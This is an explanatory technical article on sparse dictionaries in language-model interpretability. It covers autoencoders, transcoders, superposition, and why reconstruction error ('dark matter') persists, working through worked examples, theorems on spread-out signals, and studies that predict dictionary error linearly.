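# What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained in language models: reconstruction error, dense latents and thinly spread MLP computation

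## What do sparse dictionaries leave out?

A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary neural network that approximates a language model's internal activity on each token as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train these dictionaries because the directions often correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a bug in code. The sum never matches the original activity exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error, or dark matter. This error may come from concepts missing from the dictionary, mistakes in its entries, or activity that no sum of a few directions can express. A bigger dictionary would recover missing concepts, but it might not help with activity that isn't sparse.

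### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token position of its input. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. The name residual stream for the running vector follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, block $l$ of the model updates the vector in two steps:

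$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention heads $h$ carry information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Both only add their outputs to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

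An MLP layer is itself a sum. It contains a wide row of neurons, and neuron $i$ turns the input into one number $a_i(x)$, which scales a fixed output direction $d_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Some models also add a constant vector. In the simplest design, $a_i$ is a weighted sum of the input's entries with negative results set to zero, an operation called ReLU. Many recent models use gated neurons instead. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) writes these as $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A gated neuron still has a single output direction, so the formula for the layer holds exactly.

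### Superposition

This sum is hard to read as an account of the layer because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a variable that the model itself represents or computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates superposition in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data with rarely active features.

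The smallest example of superposition stores two features in a single number. Suppose a network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$, where neither feature is ever negative. If the two are never active together, a value of 3 means that the first feature is active at strength 3, and a value of −2 means that the second is active at strength 2. Setting negative values of $h$ to zero then recovers $f_1$, and doing the same to $-h$ recovers $f_2$. When both features are active, they partly cancel, which is called interference. This happens less often as the features become sparser. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of variance a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as two such features become sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

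A network that stores features in this way spreads each one over many neurons. Sparse dictionaries are meant to undo this. They have far more directions than the model has dimensions, but use only a few on any token. This assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. Neurons can also have mixed meanings without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating feature directions away from the neuron axes is enough, even if the features don't overlap.

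### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector from itself. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the latent's encoder direction, which determines how strongly it fires. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The number of latents is the dictionary's width. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, usually together with a penalty on activity. $L_0$ is the average number of active latents per token.

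The function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay on. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps every value that exceeds a learned threshold for that latent. Suppose four latents receive the values 3.5, 3.0, 0.4 and −1. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.5 and 3.0. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.3 keeps 3.5, 3.0 and 0.4, all unchanged. A TopK dictionary has an $L_0$ of $k$ by construction, so it needs no sparsity penalty. With JumpReLU, the number of active latents can vary from token to token, and the training loss includes a penalty for each active latent.

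A transcoder uses the same kind of encoder and decoder but has a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs with a ReLU and the loss

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and the last term adds up the latents' activations. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used TopK instead. The reason for the change of target lies in circuit analysis, the tracing of how one feature gives rise to another. With autoencoders before and after an MLP layer, the link between two latents runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its strength changes with the input. A transcoder stands in for the whole layer. The direct contribution of an earlier latent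 to a later one at the same token is then the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the text, and the dot product is a fixed property of the two dictionaries.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) extend this to all layers at once. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained on models at the AI company Anthropic, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

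$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction for $y^{\ell}$, the true MLP output at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared errors summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest of these dictionaries, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents.

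### Measuring the error

The standard measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For a target $t$ with mean $\bar{t}$ and reconstruction $\hat{t}$,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \hat{t}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \bar{t}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect dictionary, 1 for one that always returns the mean, and above 1 for anything worse. FVU measures error in reconstructing the activation itself for an autoencoder and in predicting the MLP output for a transcoder, so the same FVU reflects different failures.

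Suppose an activation $x = (4, 3, 1, 1)$ comes from a distribution whose mean is zero. Two latents fire, one with decoder direction $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and activation 3.5, and the other with direction $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and activation 3. With no bias, the reconstruction is $(3.5, 3, 0, 0)$ and the error is $(0.5, 0, 1, 1)$. The squared length of the error is 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25 and that of the activation is 16 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 27, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 2.25/27, or about 8.3%. A real measurement averages both squared lengths over many tokens before dividing.

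This division can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the activation had a fifth entry of 30 and the dictionary reproduced it exactly, the error would stay the same, but the FVU would drop to 2.25/927, or 0.24%. Language models do have such unusually large values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that they can concentrate up to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance along one direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The effect was much smaller in the Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction held 70 to 78% of the variance. By their formula, the fraction of variance missed outside that direction is still three to five times the overall FVU.

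### How "dark matter" changed its meaning

Anthropic researcher Chris Olah compared unseen features to dark matter, in the older astronomical sense of anything detectable only through its influence, in a short note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had trained an autoencoder that yielded 13 million features. Some represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, well over a billion in all. Most would be too rare for any dictionary that is practical to train to find. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars and then fainter ones.

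Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, soon broadened the term "dark matter" to include all the variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained, whatever the cause. They had reason to doubt that rare features accounted for all of it, since earlier fits of error against width suggested that the error would level off above zero. Ameisen and colleagues applied the term to mechanisms rather than activations, using it for the part of the model's computation that a CLT fails to capture. This part appears in their circuit diagrams as unexplained "error nodes".

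Shi and colleagues count three quantities that researchers now report under the same name: unexplained variance, the share of influence in a circuit diagram that passes through errors, and the share of prompts for which researchers judge the resulting explanation satisfying. The third measures what a method captures rather than what it misses. None of the three can be converted into another. For example, a dictionary may miss a tenth of the variance while half of the influence on an output passes through its errors, or the reverse.

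### Three sources of error

Engels and colleagues proposed a model of where an autoencoder's error comes from. They suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of $n$ feature directions $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a remainder that is not sparse:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

A dictionary with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, and learns them imperfectly, with strengths $\hat{w}_i$ and directions $\hat{y}_i$. Subtracting its output from the activation leaves

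$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{absent features}}$$

(The paper prints the middle term with the opposite sign, which does not affect the argument.) In the four-entry example, the 0.5 in the error might be introduced error, because the first latent fired at 3.5 where the feature had strength 4. One of the two 1s might be an absent feature and the other a dense component. We can tell these apart only by looking across many tokens or across dictionaries of different sizes.

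If most of the error came from features missing from the dictionary, it would shrink steadily as dictionaries grew, with common features captured before rare ones. The error would also have the same kind of structure as an activation, only smaller, so a second dictionary trained on it should find interpretable latents. Olah's telescope analogy describes this case, where the obstacle is the expense of training larger dictionaries.

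Better training or a better encoder would reduce introduced error more than extra width would. One known source of this error is the penalty on the sum of activations in older dictionaries, which pushes every latent to fire too weakly. Engels and colleagues assume that introduced error is not a linear function of the input, because the dictionary is nonlinear. This assumption is not quite safe, because if every latent fired 10% too weakly, the error would be close to a scaled copy of the input. They acknowledge that any linear part of introduced error would inflate their estimate of the dense component.

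If a dense component dominated the error, adding latents at a fixed $L_0$ would eventually stop reducing it, and the same kind of error would appear on most tokens regardless of topic. A linear map from the input might still predict the error from a dense component or from absent features, provided that it lay in directions separate from those of the learned features. Linear prediction can therefore help separate introduced error from these two parts, but distinguishing a dense component from absent features requires comparing dictionaries of different widths.

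The scheme carries over to transcoders, but linear predictability means less for a transcoder's error. An autoencoder's target is its own input, so whatever the autoencoder misses was present in that input as a vector. A transcoder's target is a nonlinear function of its input, and a feature that the MLP layer has just computed may be impossible to predict linearly from that input even if the feature is perfectly sparse. Shi and colleagues stress that even for autoencoders, the dense term is a proposed explanation, and nobody has isolated it in a trained model.

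### Dense activations and diffuse computation

Two claims about dark matter are easy to confuse: that activations have a dense component, and that MLP layers compute through many small contributions. The first is about the vector at some point in the model and the second is about how a layer computes its output from its input, so either can be true without the other.

A single neuron might fire on nearly every token, at a strength that tracks the position in the text. Its output is present almost everywhere, but one term of the MLP sum accounts for all of it. In another case, a thousand neurons might each add 0.01 along the same direction whenever a rare chemical name appears. Together they produce a single feature of strength 10 that is inactive on almost all text, and one autoencoder latent could easily represent it. The computation is still spread across all thousand neurons, and removing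 any one of them would change almost nothing.

A transcoder can have difficulty approximating diffuse computation even where the outputs look sparse. Paulo and colleagues note that, near a given input, a ReLU MLP layer acts as a linear map of relatively high rank, so its output responds to input changes along many independent directions. Near the same input, a transcoder with 32 active latents acts as a linear map of rank at most 32, so it may reproduce the output on a particular token and still respond wrongly when the input changes slightly.

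The two claims also need different evidence. The decomposition by Engels and colleagues comes from autoencoders on the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of attention and MLP layers. A dense component found there could have come from any of these. Testing whether an MLP layer spreads its computation across many neurons requires looking at the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't settle this question for transcoder latents that match no single neuron, since such a latent could combine a few neurons or many.

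## Why would a sparse dictionary miss a signal made of many small parts?

A sparse dictionary can miss a signal made of many small, independent parts even if it has a latent for each part, because training limits how many latents may fire on one token. Each part is too weak to justify activating its latent, although together the parts may outweigh everything the dictionary captures. A rare feature is missed for a different reason, which is that the dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for it.

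### When a latent is worth activating

Suppose that the decoder directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that we can choose the best activations directly instead of relying on an encoder. Let $x_i$ be the target's component along direction $i$. The loss with a penalty on the sum of activations (an L1 penalty) then splits into one term per latent, plus a constant:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 = \sum_i \Big[(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|\Big] + \text{const}$$

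So we can solve for each latent separately. For positive $z_i$ the derivative is $2(z_i - x_i) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$. If $x_i$ lies between 0 and $\lambda/2$, this value is negative and the best choice is zero. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers negative values, and the result is a rule called soft-thresholding:

$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

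A latent above the threshold lowers the loss by $(|x_i| - \lambda/2)^2$ compared with staying off. It also fires too weakly by exactly $\lambda/2$, an effect called shrinkage.

For example, let $\lambda = 2$, so that the threshold is 1, and let the target have a component of 5 along one direction and 0.8 along each of a hundred others. The latent for the strong direction has an activation of 4. The other hundred latents stay off, even though their directions together account for 64 of the target's squared length, compared with 25 for the strong direction.

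Training a JumpReLU dictionary adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its strength. The ideal rule is then for a latent to fire at full strength whenever $x_i^2 > \lambda$. This removes the shrinkage but doesn't help the small parts. Each would reduce the squared error by only 0.64, so a penalty of 1 per latent still keeps all hundred off.

TopK limits the code to $k$ active latents and has no sparsity penalty. For any chosen set of active latents, the best activations are the values $x_i$ themselves, and the squared error is the sum of $x_i^2$ over the latents left out. The best set is therefore the $k$ latents with the largest $|x_i|$, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' values as well as its own. With $k = 10$, the example's code contains the strong latent and nine of the hundred weak ones. The squared error is 58.2 out of a squared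 length of 89, or 65%.

The effects of both rules are still visible in real dictionaries, even though their directions overlap and their encoders only estimate the best activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) froze the decoder and the choice of active latents in trained autoencoders, then searched for better activation strengths. On average, the strengths rose in ReLU autoencoders, as expected after L1 shrinkage, but not in TopK autoencoders. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some latents in TopK autoencoders stop activating when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. A latent's margin over the TopK cutoff predicted whether this would happen.

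The hundred small parts are hard to represent only because they vary independently, which gives the signal a hundred separate directions. If they always varied together in fixed proportions, they would form a single direction of strength $0.8 \times \sqrt{100} = 8$, and one latent would capture it, firing at 7 under the L1 penalty.

### Two theorems about spread-out signals

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They wanted to know why autoencoder latents that seem to represent reasoning often respond to particular words instead. Their model of an activation has two parts:

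$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, I_D/D\big)$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a fixed cue, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is Gaussian noise, equally strong on average in each of $D$ directions perpendicular to the cue. The energy of $b\,g$, meaning its average squared length, is $b^2$ for any $D$, so raising $D$ spreads the same energy over more directions.

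Ma and colleagues consider a dictionary that is ideal except that it has no extra width. It contains the cue direction and all $D$ noise directions exactly, these directions are perpendicular, and the activations are optimal. Without a sparsity constraint the error would be zero, so any error must come from sparsity.

Under the L1 penalty, the cue latent fires at $a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds the threshold. The noise has a standard deviation of only $b/\sqrt{D}$ along each direction, and the threshold stays at $\lambda/2$ as $D$ grows. Measured in standard deviations, the threshold is $u = \lambda\sqrt{D}/(2b)$. The theorem bounds the average energy that the noise latents put into the reconstruction:

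$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{noise}}\rVert^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The proof applies soft-thresholding to each direction, computes the average squared output for one Gaussian value, and multiplies by $D$. Only values more than $u$ standard deviations from zero contribute, and these become exponentially rare as $u$ grows. Since $u^2$ is proportional to $D$, the recovered energy falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

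With $b = 1$ and a threshold of 0.1, the exact formula in the proof gives recovered energy of 59% at 10 dimensions, 15% at 100 and 0.02% at 1,000. The latent for a cue of strength 1 would fire at 0.9 in all three cases. The theorem somewhat overstates the failure, because a latent that fires at half the right strength still removes three quarters of the squared error along its direction. The squared error of the noise part falls by 92% at 10 dimensions, 48% at 100 and 0.3% at 1,000.

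The TopK theorem bounds the share of the noise's energy that $k$ active latents can capture:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{captured energy}]}{b^2} \;\le\; \frac{k}{D}\,\big(2\ln(2D) + 2\big)$$

The captured energy is at most $k$ times the largest squared component. The chance that any of $D$ Gaussian components exceeds a given size is at most $D$ times the chance that a single one does. Integrating this bound shows that the largest squared component averages at most $(b^2/D)(2\ln(2D) + 2)$. For a fixed $k$, the captured share therefore goes to zero as $D$ grows, at a rate of order $k \ln D / D$.

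A TopK code captures the cue much more reliably. If the cue's strength is half the typical length of the noise vector and the noise has 100 dimensions, a second bound by Ma and colleagues implies that the code omits the cue on fewer than one token in 1,000.

### How much ten latents can capture

The TopK bound is loose. For ten active latents and 100 dimensions it comes to 126%, which rules out nothing, and for 1,000 dimensions it comes to 17%. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, give an exact answer for large $D$. They asked how well the largest entries of a random vector approximate the whole vector when all entries are independent draws from one distribution. For a Gaussian, their formula implies that the largest fraction $\kappa$ of the entries holds a share

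$$\kappa + 2t\,\phi(t)$$

of the energy, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $t$ is the size that a fraction $\kappa$ of standard normal values exceeds, ignoring sign. Ten entries out of 100 give $\kappa = 0.1$, $t = 1.645$ and a share of 0.1 + 0.339, or about 44%. Ten out of 1,000 give about 8%.

The result depends on how unequal the parts are. The Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a Gaussian with the same variance, is somewhat easier to approximate:

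| Strengths of the parts | Share captured by 10 of 100 | Share captured by 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | 1% |
| Gaussian | 44% | 8% |
| Laplace | 60% | 16% |

Gribonval and colleagues also show that if the distribution has infinite variance, any fixed fraction of the entries, chosen from the largest down, captures essentially all the energy as the number of entries grows. A dictionary would handle such a signal well, because a few parts would dominate on every token even if every part were active.

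Raising $k$ captures more of the signal, but slowly. Capturing half the energy of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian requires about 124 latents per token, and capturing 90% requires about 445. A code with that many active latents is hardly sparse, and a separate dense path would be a more natural way to represent the signal.

The case is very different when the same energy lies along a single direction and the signal is present on every token. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, solved this case exactly for an L1 penalty and non-negative activations. The best dictionary needs one latent if the signal is at its minimum value on more than half of the tokens. Otherwise it needs two latents, which point in opposite directions and cover the two sides of a central value. Only one of the two fires on any token, so the signal uses at most one active latent per token.

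A TopK dictionary might use a few more latents for such a direction. Delisle and Tan point out that several partly aligned latents can reconstruct it exactly if their other components cancel. Since TopK doesn't penalise the size of activations, its loss doesn't favour one aligned latent over this group, provided the group fits within $k$. An L1 penalty does favour the aligned latent, because the group needs a larger total activation.

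How much of a signal a dictionary misses therefore depends on how many independent directions the signal has and how strong each one is compared with the threshold or with the other latents' activations, not just on how often the signal appears. A strong signal along one direction can be present on every token and need very few active latents to represent. But if a signal has a thousand independent parts, the dictionary will miss most of it wherever it appears, even if that is only one token in ten thousand.

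### Would a wider dictionary help?

The theorems assume one latent per dimension, but real dictionaries have many more. The extra latents could point in directions between the original ones, so that a single latent matches a whole combination of small parts.

Gao and colleagues tried this by training TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on pure 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. By the exact formula, 32 perpendicular latents would capture about 25% of such noise. The squared error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for residual-stream activations of similar dimension from GPT-2 small. At these rates, doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. Halving the error would take about 14 times the width on real activations and more than 30 million times on noise.

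Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with infinitely many latents could fill the space with directions and reconstruct every activation without error using just one of them, though the latents would have no useful structure. Dorrell reached a similar result for the L1 penalty. In the notation used here, adding a latent can lower the loss whenever the error vector for at least one token is longer than $\lambda/2$, and in the limit an optimal dictionary may have one latent per data point.

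In the 1,000-dimensional example above, the error vector has a length of about 1, ten times the threshold, so a new latent aligned with one token's error would lower the loss on that token. But the latent would be nearly useless on other tokens, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The dictionary would have to memorise the data, using about one latent per token. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had far too few latents for this, with 16 million latents and more than 10 billion training tokens, or at least 600 tokens per latent.

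### What an optimal dictionary can leave in the error

Dorrell's analysis also constrains the error of a dictionary of ordinary width, provided that training has reached an optimum. The error along a latent's decoder direction must equal $\lambda/2$ when the latent is active and can be at most $\lambda/2$ when it is inactive. If the error were larger for an inactive latent, switching that latent on would lower the loss. Dorrell checked the active case on an L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The training settings implied a typical error of 2.32 along the decoder direction, and the measured median across latents was 2.38.

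This rules out a large error along the positive direction of an existing latent, but not a spread-out signal, whose component along any particular direction is only about $b/\sqrt{D}$. A related condition applies to features that occur only together with others. An optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" can't leave a separate "labrador" feature entirely in the error, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The labrador feature occurs only when "dog" is on, so mixing its direction into the dog latent lowers the loss.

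Dorrell tested the 50 largest directions of the error on ordinary English web text. They satisfied the corresponding condition, and would have done so even with a penalty about a fifth to a third as large as the actual one. The conditions therefore allow many kinds of error, including absent features and a spread-out component.

### Does such a signal exist?

The argument also applies to transcoders. A transcoder's error can't be lower than the error from the best choice of $k$ latents for the MLP output with the same decoder, and it may be higher because the transcoder has to predict the activations from the MLP input. If an MLP layer's output contained a strong component spread over a thousand independent directions, a transcoder with ten active latents would miss most of it.

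But the theorems assume that activations contain Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. This assumption is convenient for proofs, but there is no particular reason to expect it to hold in a language model. If some directions carry much more variance than others, a dictionary can capture those first and lose less of the signal. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of how autoencoders train.

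Ma and colleagues selected residual-stream latents that fired more strongly on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of each latent's associated words into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they report that the inserted words activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. None of the remaining latents they examined met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The theory would predict this if reasoning were spread over many weak directions, but the experiments don't measure reconstruction error, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the information might instead be distributed across many of the dictionary's existing latents. In that case, it would be in the reconstruction rather than the error.

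## How much of the error can be predicted from the input, and what does that show?

For autoencoders on the residual stream, a linear map from the activation often predicts around half of the reconstruction error, and sometimes up to about 70%. A linear probe also predicts most of the variation in the error's size. Engels and colleagues found both patterns and concluded that much of the error consists of features the dictionaries haven't learned yet. This is plausible, but the regressions don't establish it, because a dense component and some of the dictionary's own mistakes would be just as predictable as missing features.

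### The three regressions

Engels and colleagues used public autoencoders from Gemma Scope, for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and from Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations per layer. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and measured its accuracy on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so there was little risk of overfitting.

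Let $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ be the error on activation $x$. One regression predicts its squared length and another predicts the whole vector:

$$\lVert e(x)\rVert^2 \approx a^\top x + c, \qquad e(x) \approx Bx + b$$

Here $a$ is a vector, $B$ is a square matrix, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. The accuracy measure is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for.

The squared length of the error was highly predictable. Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 70% to 95% across models, layers and dictionaries, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. On Gemma 2 9B, they also tried simpler predictors, namely the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss on the token. Each did much worse than the full activation, except that token identity did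 better in the first few layers.

The error vector was harder to predict, with an $R^2$ between 15% and 72%. This $R^2$ fell as dictionaries became wider and as more latents were active, but the $R^2$ for the error's length generally rose with the number of active latents.

The third measurement is the fraction of variance that remains unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction:

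$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx + b\big) \approx \text{FVU} \times \big(1 - R^2_{\text{error}}\big)$$

If an autoencoder has an FVU of 0.25 and the linear map predicts half of its error, about 0.125 of the activation's variance is left unexplained. Multiplying the two is only approximate because Engels and colleagues averaged the error's $R^2$ equally over dimensions, while FVU gives more weight to dimensions with more variance. They call the predicted part, $Bx + b$, linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, the linear part shrank as width increased at a fixed $L_0$, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant.

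Massive activations could distort the FVU values more than they distort the predictable share of the error. In the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the error lay along the dominant direction, even where that direction held nearly all of the variance. Dropping early tokens also reduces the distortion in some models. Excluding just the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

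### What nonlinear error measures

An autoencoder's error is its input minus its output, and the input is trivially a linear function of itself. Predicting the error is therefore equivalent to predicting the reconstruction. If $Cx + c'$ is the best linear prediction of $\hat{x}$, the best linear prediction of $x - \hat{x}$ is $x - Cx - c'$. Subtracting this from the error gives

$$e_{\text{nonlinear}}(x) = (x - \hat{x}) - (x - Cx - c') = -\big(\hat{x} - Cx - c'\big)$$

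So the nonlinear error is the negative of the part of the dictionary's output that isn't a linear function of the activation. Its size measures how nonlinear the dictionary is. A perfect autoencoder would have no nonlinear error. An autoencoder that always returned the mean activation would have none either, despite an FVU of 1, because its entire error would be a linear function of the input.

This makes it risky to equate nonlinear error with introduced error, the error from wrong directions or strengths for learned features. Suppose an activation has one dimension and takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. The dictionary has a single latent with exactly the right direction, but its threshold is too high, so that it misses the values 1 and 2:

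| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Error | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best linear prediction of the error | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nonlinear error | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Nothing is missing from this dictionary and the activation has no dense component, so all of the error is introduced error. The linear prediction still accounts for 45% of the error's variance, and that share would count as linear error.

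### Why the error's length is predictable

Engels and colleagues explain the predictable length with a calculation about sums of features. Let $x = \sum_i w_i y_i$, where the directions $y_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The squared length of $x$ is then $\sum_i w_i^2$. In the simplest case, each feature is either off, with $w_i = 0$, or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. In both cases $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, so a probe that adds up the directions weighted by their strengths gives the exact answer:

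$$a = \sum_i s_i y_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad a^\top x = \sum_i s_i w_i = \sum_i w_i^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2$$

For instance, suppose three features have strengths 2, 3 and 5, and only the first and last are on. The squared length is 2² + 5² = 29, and the probe also gives 2 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 29.

When a feature's strength varies, the prediction is no longer exact, because doubling the strength doubles the probe's output but quadruples the squared length. For Poisson-distributed strengths with mean 1, Engels and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of $6/\sqrt{44}$, or about 0.90, and so an $R^2$ of 82%. (The paper prints 0.73 because of an arithmetic error.) For rare features with exponentially distributed strengths, a similar calculation gives an $R^2$ of 75%. Both $R^2$ values fall within the measured range. The squared length of independent Gaussian noise with mean zero has no linear relationship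 with the noise vector, so its $R^2$ would be zero.

Real feature directions overlap somewhat, so Engels and colleagues checked the argument on reconstructions, which are sums of known directions. They trained a probe to predict a reconstruction's squared length from the reconstruction itself. The probe's dot product with each latent's direction was close to that latent's average activation, roughly as the theory predicts.

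If the error is a sum of rare, nearly perpendicular features, its length should be predictable. But a predictable length doesn't show that the error has this structure. It might only mean that the activation contains information about which texts are hard to reconstruct. Suppose the error always points in a random direction, with length 5 on computer code and length 2 on other text. If the activation contains a feature for code, a linear probe can predict the squared length perfectly by returning 25 when that feature is on and 4 when it is off, even though no linear map could predict the error vector.

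The calculation doesn't require sparsity either. If feature strengths are fixed, the probe is exact even when each feature is active half of the time. The length test can be evidence against some kinds of noise, but it can't show that the error consists of a few active features.

### Do linear and nonlinear error differ?

Engels and colleagues applied the length test separately to activations, reconstructions and the parts of the error, using 329 autoencoders in total. The squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable. The length of the linear error was also highly predictable, but the length of the nonlinear error was notably less so. They concluded that nonlinear error probably isn't a sparse sum of the model's features.

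They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. They chose a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of about 60, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. After training on about 100 million tokens, the new autoencoders explained about 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error (FVUs of about 0.54 and 0.59).

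The latents of the linear-error dictionary were also slightly easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples that strongly activated it, then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent was active in other passages. Across 1,000 random latents from each dictionary, its predictions were about five percentage points better for the linear-error latents at all levels of activation.

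Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from the errors of a single dictionary. By the formula of Gribonval and colleagues discussed earlier, if the new autoencoders also used about 60 active latents, perpendicular latents could capture only about 13% of Gaussian noise spread evenly over the model's 3,584 dimensions. Both parts of the error therefore seem to have much more structure than such noise. This structure needn't be sparse, because noise concentrated in a few strong directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

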